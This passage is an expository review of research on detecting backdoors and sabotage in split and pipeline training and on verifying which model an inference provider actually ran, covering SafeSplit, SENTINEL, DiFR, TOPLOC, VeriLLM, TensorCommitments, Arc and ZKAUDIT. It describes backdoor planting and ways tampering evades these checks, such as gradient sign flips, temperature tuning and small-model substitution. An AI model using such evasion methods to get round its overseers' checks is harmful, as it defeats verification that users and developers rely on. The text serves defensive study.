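One measure is based on how each client changed the weights. The server subtracts the previous weights from the new ones, uses a discrete cosine transform to express the difference as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slow waves, which carry the broad pattern of the change. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to alter this pattern strongly, because it has to overturn something the model has already learned. Each client's score is the total distance between its pattern and the most similar patterns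 from other turns.

The other measure looks at direction. If *B*ₜ and *B*ₜ₋₁ are the weights after and before a client's turn, the angle between them is

*θ* = arccos( *B*ₜ · *B*ₜ₋₁ / (‖*B*ₜ‖ ‖*B*ₜ₋₁‖) ).

Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives an angle of 45 degrees, while moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0) gives zero, because only the size has changed. The score reflects how quickly such angles change from one turn to the next.

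The server accepts a version only if its scores are among the *N*/2 + 1 lowest on both measures. Otherwise, it goes back to the most recent version that passes, and the next client continues from there.

The main tests used ten clients, two of them malicious, and five datasets of small images. Backdoor success is the share of images with the chosen feature for which the model gives the attacker's answer.

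| Images | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature is part of the scene | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, feature is an added mark | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Clothing | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
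| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Traffic signs | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

A success rate slightly above zero does not necessarily mean that a backdoor survived, because a clean model's ordinary mistakes sometimes match the attacker's answer. SafeSplit also remained effective when the attacker knew the two measures and trained to evade them. Krum and two other defences from federated learning did not stop the backdoor, even after Rieger and colleagues adapted them where necessary.

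The paper gives no rate at which the server rejects honest clients. The rule works by rank, so with ten stored versions, four always fail each measure, even if all ten clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues write that honest clients are rejected only occasionally, and a rejected client may take part again in later rounds. With no attack, SafeSplit lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.3 to 66.6 per cent. The loss in accuracy might mainly affect hospitals with unusual patients, because their changes to the model differ most from the rest.

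### Pipelines: checking what passes between stages

In a pipeline, a fault at one stage passes through every later stage, so an honest worker may appear to have caused it. The surest check is for a second worker to repeat each computation, but this halves the speed of training. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that avoids this repetition. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, the company behind Unextractable Protocol Models. In both, strangers pool their computers to train a language model. In *SENTINEL*, several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches of text.

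A trusted computer, the verifier, sits between each pair of stages and reads everything that passes. It keeps a running average of the activations,

*m*ₜ = *β m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *h̄*ₜ,

where *h̄*ₜ is the average over the stage's workers at step *t* and *β* is 0.9. If the old running average is (2, 5) and the workers now average (3, 4), the new value is (2.1, 4.9). The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with *β* at 0.8.

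When a worker sends activations *h*, the verifier measures their distance Γ from the previous running average. It compares Γ with recent honest distances, whose quartiles are *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, and flags the worker if

|Γ − *q*₂| ≥ *k*(*q*₃ − *q*₁).

The conventional value of *k* is 1.5, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms below a target such as 1 per cent. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and *k* is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. Distance here is the average absolute difference from the running average. If the running average is (2, 5), a worker who sends (3, 4) has a distance of 1.0 and passes, while one who sends (−2, −5) has a distance of 7 and fails. A worker who copies the running average also fails, because a distance of zero is below the accepted range.

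The verifier uses four distances: the average absolute difference, a similar comparison of standardised values, the share of entries with opposite signs, and a comparison of the values' overall distribution. A worker that fails on any one of them is flagged. Five flags or a single extreme deviation lead to a ban, but 100 consecutive clean steps remove one flag. To keep later workers from being flagged for an earlier fault, the verifier signals later verifiers to ignore the affected batch and replaces the batch's gradients with the running average. If it flags more than half the workers at a stage, it treats this as a shift in the training itself and clears the flags.

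### The convergence guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee about training with undetected tampering. Over *T* steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

(*L*₀ − *L*\*)/(*αT*) + (*Cζ*² + *Dσ*²)/*α*.

Here *L*₀ is the starting loss, *L*\* is a lower limit on the loss, *σ*² measures the ordinary randomness of training, and *ζ* is the most that undetected tampering can change the gradient. The constants *α*, *C* and *D* depend on the training settings. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. In the proof, *ζ* is proportional to the detection threshold *τ*, so a stricter threshold should bring training closer to a point where the loss is flat.

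The result assumes trusted verifiers, honest workers at the first and last stages, an honest warm-up period, and fewer than half malicious workers at every stage. It also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler training algorithm than the experiments used. A separate formula gives the number of malicious workers that random assignment can tolerate. With 16 stages of 100 workers, up to 492 of the 1,600 workers can be malicious at 99 per cent confidence. With the eight workers per stage used in the main experiments, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no assurance.

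The link between *ζ* and *τ* has a gap. The proof shows that a sufficiently small change always goes undetected, but the guarantee requires the converse, that every undetected change is small. Suppose the running average is again (2, 5) and the honest activations are (3, 4). A worker who sends (1, 6) instead changes both numbers by 2, yet the average absolute difference from the running average is still 1.0. The other distances would catch some such changes, but four summary numbers cannot uniquely determine a list of thousands of activations.

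### Detection rates up to 4 billion parameters

The main experiments trained a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. SENTINEL caught at least 92 per cent of malicious workers for every kind of fault in the activations. With SENTINEL, the final loss was between 3.81 and 3.84, compared with 3.82 without an attack and up to 11.76 with an attack and no verifier.

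Four of the 12 kinds of gradient fault were never detected, and all four reversed the signs of some or all entries. The final loss in those runs was 3.89 to 3.99, making perplexity 8 to 19 per cent higher than without an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected faults as limited. It is small compared with a collapsed training run, but it might still matter to a developer paying for the training.

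Other runs mixed several kinds of fault.

| Model and text | Faults in | Malicious workers banned | Banned workers who were malicious | Final loss | Final loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion, C4 | Activations and gradients | 92% | 84% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion, OpenWebText | Activations and gradients | 87% | 92% | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion, FineWeb-EDU | Activations | 97% | 95% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
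| Llama-3, 4 billion, FineWeb | Activations | 69% | 95% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

The largest run used 176 workers, and nearly a third of the malicious ones escaped a ban. It lasted 5,000 steps with 96 text sequences per step, far short of a full training run. Results also varied with the type of fault. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL banned every malicious worker that sent out-of-date activations, but only 37.5 per cent of the workers it banned were malicious.

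The check needs little computing. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs 15 cents an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker. The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback, because the verifier reads activations and gradients, from which other researchers have recovered private text. If the participants also used Unextractable Protocol Models, the verifier would have to transform its running averages whenever the weights changed.

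Final loss is a reasonable measure of sabotage that stops a model from learning. It would not reveal a backdoor, which leaves ordinary answers intact, and Dolatabadi and colleagues place backdoors outside SENTINEL's scope. The other three teams could measure backdoors because they had planted them and knew which feature to test. A developer would not know which feature to test, and an attacker could choose a kind of backdoor that none of the teams tried.

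Checks that compare participants with one another miss any fault that most of them share. If most hospitals record the same wrong diagnosis, or a language model learns something dangerous from ordinary training text, honest contributions introduce the fault and the checks don't detect it, so the developer still has to test the finished model.

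## Experiments in checking which model produced an answer

Testing the finished model protects users only if their answers come from that same model. The provider, the company that runs the model, may swap in a smaller one, compress the weights to save money or add hidden instructions to the prompt. It may also make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the service from choosing the most likely next token, and some English questions received answers with Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison of companies serving Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some of these companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference on rough statistics about how the model used outside tools.

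### Comparing answers with a reference sample

A checker can test whether a provider is using the right model with only a sample of the provider's answers and a sample from a reference copy of that model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a statistical test to decide whether the two samples come from the same distribution. The provider and the reference model must receive the same kinds of prompt and use the same settings.

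The test relies on a measure *k* of how alike two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are two reference answers and *y* and *y*′ are two of the provider's, the statistic is

*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average over many pairs. When the two models are the same, answers from different sources are as alike as answers from one source, and *D* is zero. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the provider's model is evenly divided. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two of the provider's with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. *D* is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18. A finite sample rarely gives exactly zero, so the checker also needs to know how large *D* becomes by chance, for example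 by comparing two reference samples with each other.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used tests of this kind to audit popular commercial services, and released a million answers from five models for others to practise on. A later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, compares each of the provider's answers with about 100 from a local copy of the model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test could not reliably distinguish the original model from one whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits, a form of quantization, which is a common way to cut costs.

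### Why the same model gives different answers

A checker who has the reference weights can run the prompt again, but a different answer doesn't prove that a different model was used. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. At a temperature setting of zero they always take the token with the highest score, or logit, but their answers can still vary. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical runs of one large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

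The variation comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences in rounding are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two have nearly equal logits, and everything after that token may then be different. Thinking Machines Lab removed much of this variation with special software on fixed hardware, but this does not help a checker whose machines differ from the provider's.

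The checker can avoid the problem by giving the reference model the provider's whole answer instead of generating a new one. At each position, the model calculates the logits for the next token from the provider's text up to that point, so an early difference does not carry over to later tokens. This is also faster than generation, because a model can process a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put it at three to five times the speed.

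### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Their main method also removes the randomness in choosing tokens. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The provider's software adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's logit ℓᵢ,

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T g*ᵢ,

and picks the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can calculate the same totals. The score for each position is the total for the checker's choice minus the total for the provider's choice.

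Suppose a model is choosing between "mild" and "severe" to describe a disease, with logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and a temperature of 1. Adding random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9 gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "severe". A provider scores zero at this position if its text contains "severe" and 0.3, the difference between the totals, if it contains "mild". Rounding changes the choice mostly when two totals are almost equal, so the resulting score is very small. A compressed model changes the logits more and tends to produce larger scores. The checker caps extreme values, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

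Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, using about a million output tokens for most configurations. When the provider was honest, provider and checker agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Minor changes often left more than 95 per cent of tokens the same, so detecting them requires many tokens. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

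| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These values cover every possible threshold, including ones with many false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the checker needed about 1,000 tokens to separate the 4-bit weights perfectly, and could not detect the temperature change even with 10,000. When the checker used the same type of processor and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change in the table.

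A checker without the seed can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are under the reference model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes five to ten times as many samples as a comparison that uses the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat the method by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average improbability matches what the checker expects. In the experiments, this adjustment reduced detection almost to chance but hardly affected the comparison that used the seed.

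Few providers let customers set the seed in a known way, so Karvonen and colleagues surveyed commercial services at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B and scored how far about 500,000 tokens per company diverged from the output of their own copy. Groq's scores were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older built-in prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Because a high score can come from either a degraded model or an outdated prompt, it is a reason to ask the provider what it changed. A low score is not conclusive either, because a provider could run the right model only for requests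 at temperature zero.

### Fingerprints of activations

Tokens carry little information about the computation behind them, since different models can produce the same token. The check is much more sensitive if the provider sends some of its activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses activations from the model's last hidden layer. After every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values and their positions. Rounding changes large values less than small ones, so the largest values are the easiest to reproduce on other machines.

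Sending each position and value separately would take six bytes per pair. The provider instead finds a polynomial that passes through all the pairs and sends only its coefficients, at two bytes each. Suppose the three largest activations are 3, 6 and 18, at positions 1, 2 and 4. The polynomial *x*² + 2 gives these values at those positions, so the provider sends the coefficients 1, 0 and 2. The checker runs the reference model on the same text, finds the positions of its own largest activations, and compares its values there with the polynomial's. (The real system uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, which avoids rounding errors in the polynomial itself.)

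The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for 128 values. The full activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about 1,000 times as much.

The checker splits each number into an exponent, which sets its rough size, and the remaining digits. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
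|---|---|
| The right model, on various processors and software | At most 28 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to advertise vitamins | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. They chose the limits after examining the errors from the same experiments, so the perfect score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, though the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that other limits would also have worked. The margin was much smaller between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or a little extra training to be harder to detect.

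Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint to detect such small changes. The provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, multiply the activations by it to get a short list of numbers, and measure the distance between their two lists. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 tokens were enough to detect the 8-bit stored results. For the same accuracy, the method required sending 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC.

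Neither fingerprint proves that the model chose the words. A provider could write an answer with a small model, run the large model once over the finished text and send valid activations. That pass costs less than generating the answer with the large model. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this substitution. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints with the token comparison, which tests the choice of words.

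### Several checkers for a model in pieces

These methods assume that one checker can run the whole model. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a pipeline in which several untrusted computers hold copies of each segment, as in SENTINEL. For each segment, a random draw picks one computer to work on the answer and several others to check it.

As the text passes through the segments, a scheduler records the activations at every boundary, and each worker signs a commitment to what it sent. Once the answer is complete, the checkers for each segment run their own copy of it on the recorded input activations and compare the results with the worker's. Checkers for different segments can work at the same time. Those for the last segment also confirm that the final activations lead to the tokens in the answer, which addresses the trick of writing the answer with a small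 model.

A checker might save effort by approving everything. To prevent this, each checker must commit to its own activations before a second random draw selects which numbers it has to reveal. A checker that did no work could not produce those numbers and would lose a deposit.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on ten computers with Qwen2.5-7B. When two different machines ran the original model, 1,240 of 3,584 activations matched exactly and nearly all the rest were close. When one machine ran a compressed version, only 29 matched exactly. They report detecting more than 99.8 per cent of each kind of cheating they tried, within three seconds.

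The overhead of checking is less clear. The abstract puts it at about 1 per cent of the resources used to produce the answer, and the results section gives 0.78 per cent. In the breakdown of delays, checking takes 3.5 per cent of the 1.37 seconds for a complete request. The 1 per cent figure also appears in a formula that equates the overhead with the prompt's share of the text, but that share was 80 per cent in the main test, where the prompt had 512 tokens and the answer 128. Delay also understates the computation, because several checkers repeat each segment in parallel.

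The design assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, even if dishonest ones dominate a particular committee. A worker whose answer the committee rejects can appeal to a larger committee, and if the appeal succeeds, the checkers who voted against the worker lose their deposits. Appeals protect honest workers better than they protect users, because a worker has no reason to appeal when a corrupt committee approves a bad answer. The user then depends on an honest checker to prove the error.

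### Short commitments instead of a rerun

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object that TOPLOC's checker must run the model again, which takes a powerful graphics processor and exposes activations that may reveal private text. In their system, the provider commits to the activations of every block of layers before it knows which layers the checker will examine. The checker then selects some layers and asks for particular numbers from them, with proofs that the numbers match the commitment. It recalculates only those numbers, using the published weights. If the provider has committed to activations (2, 5) entering a layer, and the weights for one output are (1, 3), that output should be 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17, so a provider that committed to 12 would fail the check.

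Their comparison used LLaMA2-13B, which took 10.2 seconds to produce an answer.

| | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's graphics memory | 71 GB | None |
| Provider's extra time | 141 ms | 99 ms |
| Checker's time | 81 ms | 12 ms |
| Tampering detected | 83% | 96% |

TensorCommitments adds work equal to 0.97 per cent of the time taken to produce the answer for the provider, and 0.12 per cent for the checker. The detection rates are probably biased towards TensorCommitments, because Baser and colleagues designed several of the attacks to leave the largest activations in the last layer, which TOPLOC reads, almost unchanged. The two systems did about equally well at detecting the hidden instructions from the TOPLOC experiments. When the provider rounded weights to 4 bits, TensorCommitments detected the change 90 per cent of the time and TOPLOC 62 per cent.

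The saving comes from checking only a sample of the computation. Suppose the provider has tampered with one layer, the checker selects that layer with probability *p*, and a share *ρ* of its numbers are wrong by more than the tolerance for rounding. If the checker tests *k* of them at random, the chance of accepting the answer is at most about

1 − *p*[1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*k*].

With *p* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, this comes to 0.54, so one audit could miss the tampering more than half the time. It helps to audit the most influential layers more often, but a provider who knows the policy can tamper elsewhere. When the checker always audited those layers, every attack by such a provider escaped detection, though only 4 per cent changed the output. When the checker chose layers at random, 20 per cent of attacks escaped, and 11 per cent both escaped and changed the output.

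Baser and colleagues state that, unlike a zero-knowledge proof of every operation, the system does not prove that the whole computation is correct. It also depends on a one-time setup using secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge commitments.

### How many answers to check

Because running these checks on every answer would be expensive, a checker would normally pick answers at random. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 2 per cent of answers and the check always recognises a substitute. Each randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 0.98, so the chance that 150 checks find at least one substitute is

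1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

Rarer substitution takes many more checks to detect. If 0.2 per cent of answers were substituted, 150 checks would find a substitute only 26 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,500. A test that recognised only 80 per cent of the substitutes it examined would still find one 91 per cent of the time with 150 checks in the first case.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If each answer checked has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, 150 checks of an honest provider would produce at least one alarm 78 per cent of the time. The checker would need to retest flagged answers with a stricter method before accusing the provider.

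The calculation also requires the checker to judge each answer separately. Fingerprints can allow this, but the token comparison sometimes needs thousands of tokens, in which case it gives one result for a whole batch. If only 2 per cent of the batch came from the cheaper model, the average score might hardly change. The provider must also be unable to predict which answers the checker will examine, or it could run the right model just for those.

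### Closed and divided models

Even a perfect match shows only which computation ran. If the retina model misdiagnosed a rare disease during the audit, it would make the same mistake in use and still pass every check described here.

Most of these checks also need the model's weights, so a developer that keeps its weights secret can run the checks on a contractor, but an outside auditor cannot. In the retina model, the cloud firm could give a second company a copy of the middle layers and let it check them as in VeriLLM. For the same check on the hospital's layers, the hospital would have to share those layers and data from its patients. Secure hardware may make this sharing unnecessary, because the processor can sign a statement about which model it loaded.

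An auditor without the weights or special hardware could still save a set of answers on the day of the audit and later compare them with new answers to the same inputs, as in *Model Equality Testing*. For a U-shaped split, the hospital would have to run its layers on the test inputs and hand over the outputs. The auditor would need to collect a new set of answers after every authorised update and keep the inputs secret so that nobody could prepare for them.

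## Cryptographic audits: protocols and prototypes

Checking which model produced an answer usually requires access to the model's weights, and often to users' prompts. Cryptographers have developed two ways to avoid this. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several computers calculate a result together from numbers that none of them can read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the model's holder does the calculation alone and then proves that the result is correct without revealing the model.

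### Calculating with secret shares

Most MPC systems for machine learning use secret sharing. Suppose two hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a rare eye disease. Hospital A has 12 and Hospital B has 30, but neither will reveal its number. They work modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Hospital A picks two random numbers, 57 and 80, then chooses a third, 77, so that the three sum to 214, which leaves a remainder of 12. These numbers are called shares, and the hospital sends one to each of three computers. Hospital B splits its 30 in the same way.

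| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's shares | 57 | 80 | 77 | 12 |
| Hospital B's shares | 5 | 61 | 65 | 30 |
| Sum | 62 | 40 | 41 | 42 |

Each computer adds the two shares it holds, and the three sums together give the right answer, 42. Even if two computers compared their shares, they would see only random numbers.

Addition needs no messages between the computers, but multiplying two secret numbers does, and a neural network multiplies secret weights by secret inputs millions of times. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against computers that cheat, would take as much as 5 petabytes of traffic, or $450,000 in cloud fees.

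Training on shares protects the patients and the developer, but it leaves an auditor only random numbers to inspect. The usual solution is to give a trusted auditor the data, the model and the predictions. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives up the privacy the encryption provided, and that the auditor still can't tell whether it received what the system actually used. After a misdiagnosis, a hospital could correct its labels before the audit, or the developer could submit a better model. To rule this out, the auditor would have to watch all of training and every prediction. The parties could instead keep a single MPC running from training until the last audit, but MPC slows down badly as more parties join, and someone would have to look after the shares for years.

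### Receipts that link an audit to the original data

Lycklama and colleagues built a system called Arc that keeps training, prediction and audit separate and links them with receipts. The receipts contain commitments to the hidden data, so nobody can change it unnoticed. Suppose several hospitals supply photographs and diagnoses for the retina model, the cloud firm owns the model, and a clinic uses it for diagnoses. Arc then works as follows.

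1. **Training.** Each hospital commits to its data and sends shares of the data to a group of computers, which check that the shares match the commitment. The computers train the model, commit to it and to the random numbers used in training, and sign the list of commitments. Each hospital checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs it too. The firm receives the model and this training receipt.
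2. **Prediction.** The firm enters the model as shares, and the computers check it against the training receipt. They compute a diagnosis for the clinic's photograph, commit to the photograph and the diagnosis, and sign again. The firm adds its signature. The clinic receives the diagnosis and a receipt that covers both training and prediction.
3. **Audit.** Months later, the clinic doubts the diagnosis. It presents the receipt and chooses from a list of permitted audit functions. The clinic, the firm and the hospitals all enter their data again as shares. The computers check the signatures and commitments, run the audit function and reveal the result only to the clinic.

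If a hospital enters altered labels at the audit, the labels don't match its commitment, and the protocol identifies the hospital. The protocol also identifies any party that quits the computation early, because otherwise a party could block an unwelcome audit without consequences.

When one company trains or runs the model on unencrypted data, Arc requires a zero-knowledge proof of that step. No independent computer takes part, so the company's signature alone would be weak evidence.

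Lycklama and colleagues prove Arc secure against an attacker who controls parties in all three phases and can deviate from the protocol in any way. The proof assumes that at least one computer in each encrypted phase and at least one of the parties that supply data or receive results are honest. Faster MPC protocols, including those in the experiments, need most of the computers to be honest. The commitments also depend on a one-time setup that uses a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could later pass off altered data as the original.

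An audit requires every hospital to keep exactly the data it committed to. A hospital that later deleted one patient's record at the patient's request would fail the check in the same way as one that had tampered with its labels.

### Checking a commitment at a random point

Arc checks the data by treating them as a polynomial. Suppose a hospital's data are the three numbers (2, 5, 1). The polynomial is

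*g*(*B*) = 2*B* + 5*B*² + *B*³,

and the hospital commits to it during training. At the audit, the hospital enters its data again and the computers draw a random value for *B*, say 3. They calculate 6 + 45 + 27 = 78 from the shares. The hospital then has to prove that the polynomial it committed to also equals 78 at that point, which the commitment scheme lets it do without revealing the coefficients. If it had entered (2, 5, 2) instead, the computers would get 105, which is 4 modulo 101. The hospital could not prove that the original polynomial equals 4.

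The computers must draw the point after the hospital has entered its data. A hospital that knew the point would be 3 could enter (5, 4, 1), because 15 + 36 + 27 is also 78. These two polynomials agree only at 0 and 3, so a random point would expose the change 99 times out of 101. In general, the chance of missing a change to *d* numbers is at most *d*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus. Arc uses a modulus with more than 70 digits, so this chance is negligible even for millions of numbers.

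Revealing 78 would leak information, since anyone who knew two of the three numbers could work out the third. The hospital therefore commits to a random number, called a mask, and enters it as shares before the computers draw the point. If the mask is 40, the computers reveal 78 + 40 = 118, which is 17 modulo 101. Any set of data could produce 17 with a suitable mask, so revealing 17 leaks nothing about the data. If the hospital could choose the mask after learning the point, it could cheat by entering the altered data with a mask of 13, since 4 + 13 is also 17.

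This check is fast because each computer only has to add its shares and multiply them by known powers of *B*. Lycklama and colleagues also tested two slower alternatives. One recomputes a standard hash, a kind of fingerprint, on the shares, which takes many steps that require the computers to exchange messages. The other uses Pedersen commitments, which are easier to check but require a separate commitment for every number in the data and the model.

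### What the clinic can ask

One audit function tests robustness. The computers add random noise to the clinic's photograph many times and count how often the diagnosis stays the same. A statistical test turns the count into a yes or no. The fairness function tests whether the model treats similar people alike. It works the same way, but the noise changes features that a regulator or another expert has said should make little difference to the answer. A model could pass this test for one patient and still misdiagnose one ethnic group more often than others.

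Another function scores each training example for its influence on the diagnosis. It runs the training photographs and the clinic's photograph through the model up to its last hidden layer, then sorts the training photographs by how close they are to the clinic's. Suppose the model answered "diseased" and there are three training photographs, labelled diseased, healthy and diseased from nearest to farthest. If only the nearest neighbour decides the answer, their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The negative score means the healthy example counted against the diagnosis.

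Arc can also attribute a suspicious diagnosis to a whole hospital. It makes the model unlearn one hospital's data at a time and measures whether the diagnosis becomes weaker. This could help identify who planted a backdoor, which is difficult to do under secure aggregation. The method requires extra training for every hospital, and it is not one of the four functions that Lycklama and colleagues timed.

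The fourth function they timed measures how much each input feature contributed to the model's answer. It replaces some features with values from the training data, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. With 1,000 combinations of features and 10,000 training examples, this would take 10 million predictions on shares.

The answers can reveal private information, such as which of a hospital's patients most resemble the clinic's, so Lycklama and colleagues advise choosing carefully which functions to permit. All these functions examine a single prediction, and only after someone becomes suspicious. If the retina model misses a disease and the clinic never finds out, nobody requests an audit. A developer who wants to know how often the model is wrong still needs to test it on many patients.

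### What Arc costs

Lycklama and colleagues measured how much time each way of checking commitments added to training on shares.

| Model | Parameters | Training on shares | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, predicting income | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1 minute | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
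| AlexNet variant, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4 minutes | 10 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, a language model, one epoch of fine-tuning | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc added less than 0.2 per cent to the BERT run. The main obstacle is the encrypted training, which took 5.4 days for a single pass through 2,500 examples.

The table also shows the most favourable conditions, in which three computers shared a fast local network and the protocol assumed that they followed the rules, though they might try to read the data. Protecting the BERT run against computers that cheat raised the training time to 4.2 weeks, and Arc added 29 minutes. Without that protection, training took 17 weeks on a simulated long-distance network. Lycklama and colleagues did not train or audit BERT with both a long-distance network and cheating computers, because they considered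 this at or beyond the limits of current methods.

Many of these times are projections. The researchers timed five batches of training for the long-distance network and 50 for the protocols that withstand cheating. They extrapolated further for BERT and for some of the larger runs with hashing and Pedersen commitments, so the 16-week figure is probably a projection too.

For each prediction, the clinic stores a 720-byte receipt, whatever the size of the model and the training data. Hashing needs 608 bytes, while Pedersen commitments for BERT need 11 gigabytes. Producing the receipt takes at least ten times as long as the encrypted prediction, but that is still only a few seconds for the smallest model and a few minutes for BERT.

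### How a zero-knowledge proof works

MPC needs all the parties to take part in the audit. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that the model's holder produces alone and anyone can check later. To make one, the holder first turns every step of the computation into equations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the equation for rounding *a*/*c* to the nearest whole number *b*:

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than 2*c*.

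For 7/3, the correct answer is 2, and the equation becomes 17 = 12 + 5. A holder who claimed 3 would need *r* = −1, which is out of range.

A neural network produces millions of such equations. The holder writes all the intermediate numbers into a table, encodes the table as polynomials and commits to them. The checker then tests the equations at random points, much as Arc does. A single wrong number makes an equation fail at almost every point. Random masks keep the numbers secret.

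Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used this method in ZKAUDIT, an early audit system for neural networks. The developer publishes commitments to each training example and to the final weights, and proves that it produced those weights by training a known architecture on those examples. An auditor can then send a function to run on the data or the weights. The developer returns the answer with a proof, and the auditor learns nothing else about the data or weights. The architecture stays public, and the system does not protect against poisoned training data.

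At the highest precision, proving one training step on a single photograph took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. At that rate, proving one pass through 15,557 photographs of skin diseases would take about 59 days on one machine. The researchers trained their models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the training. Rounding the numbers to suit the proofs reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of photographs.

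The audits themselves varied widely in price:

| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model rank a given film, to within 5 percentage points? | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Does any training photograph closely resemble a copyrighted one? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
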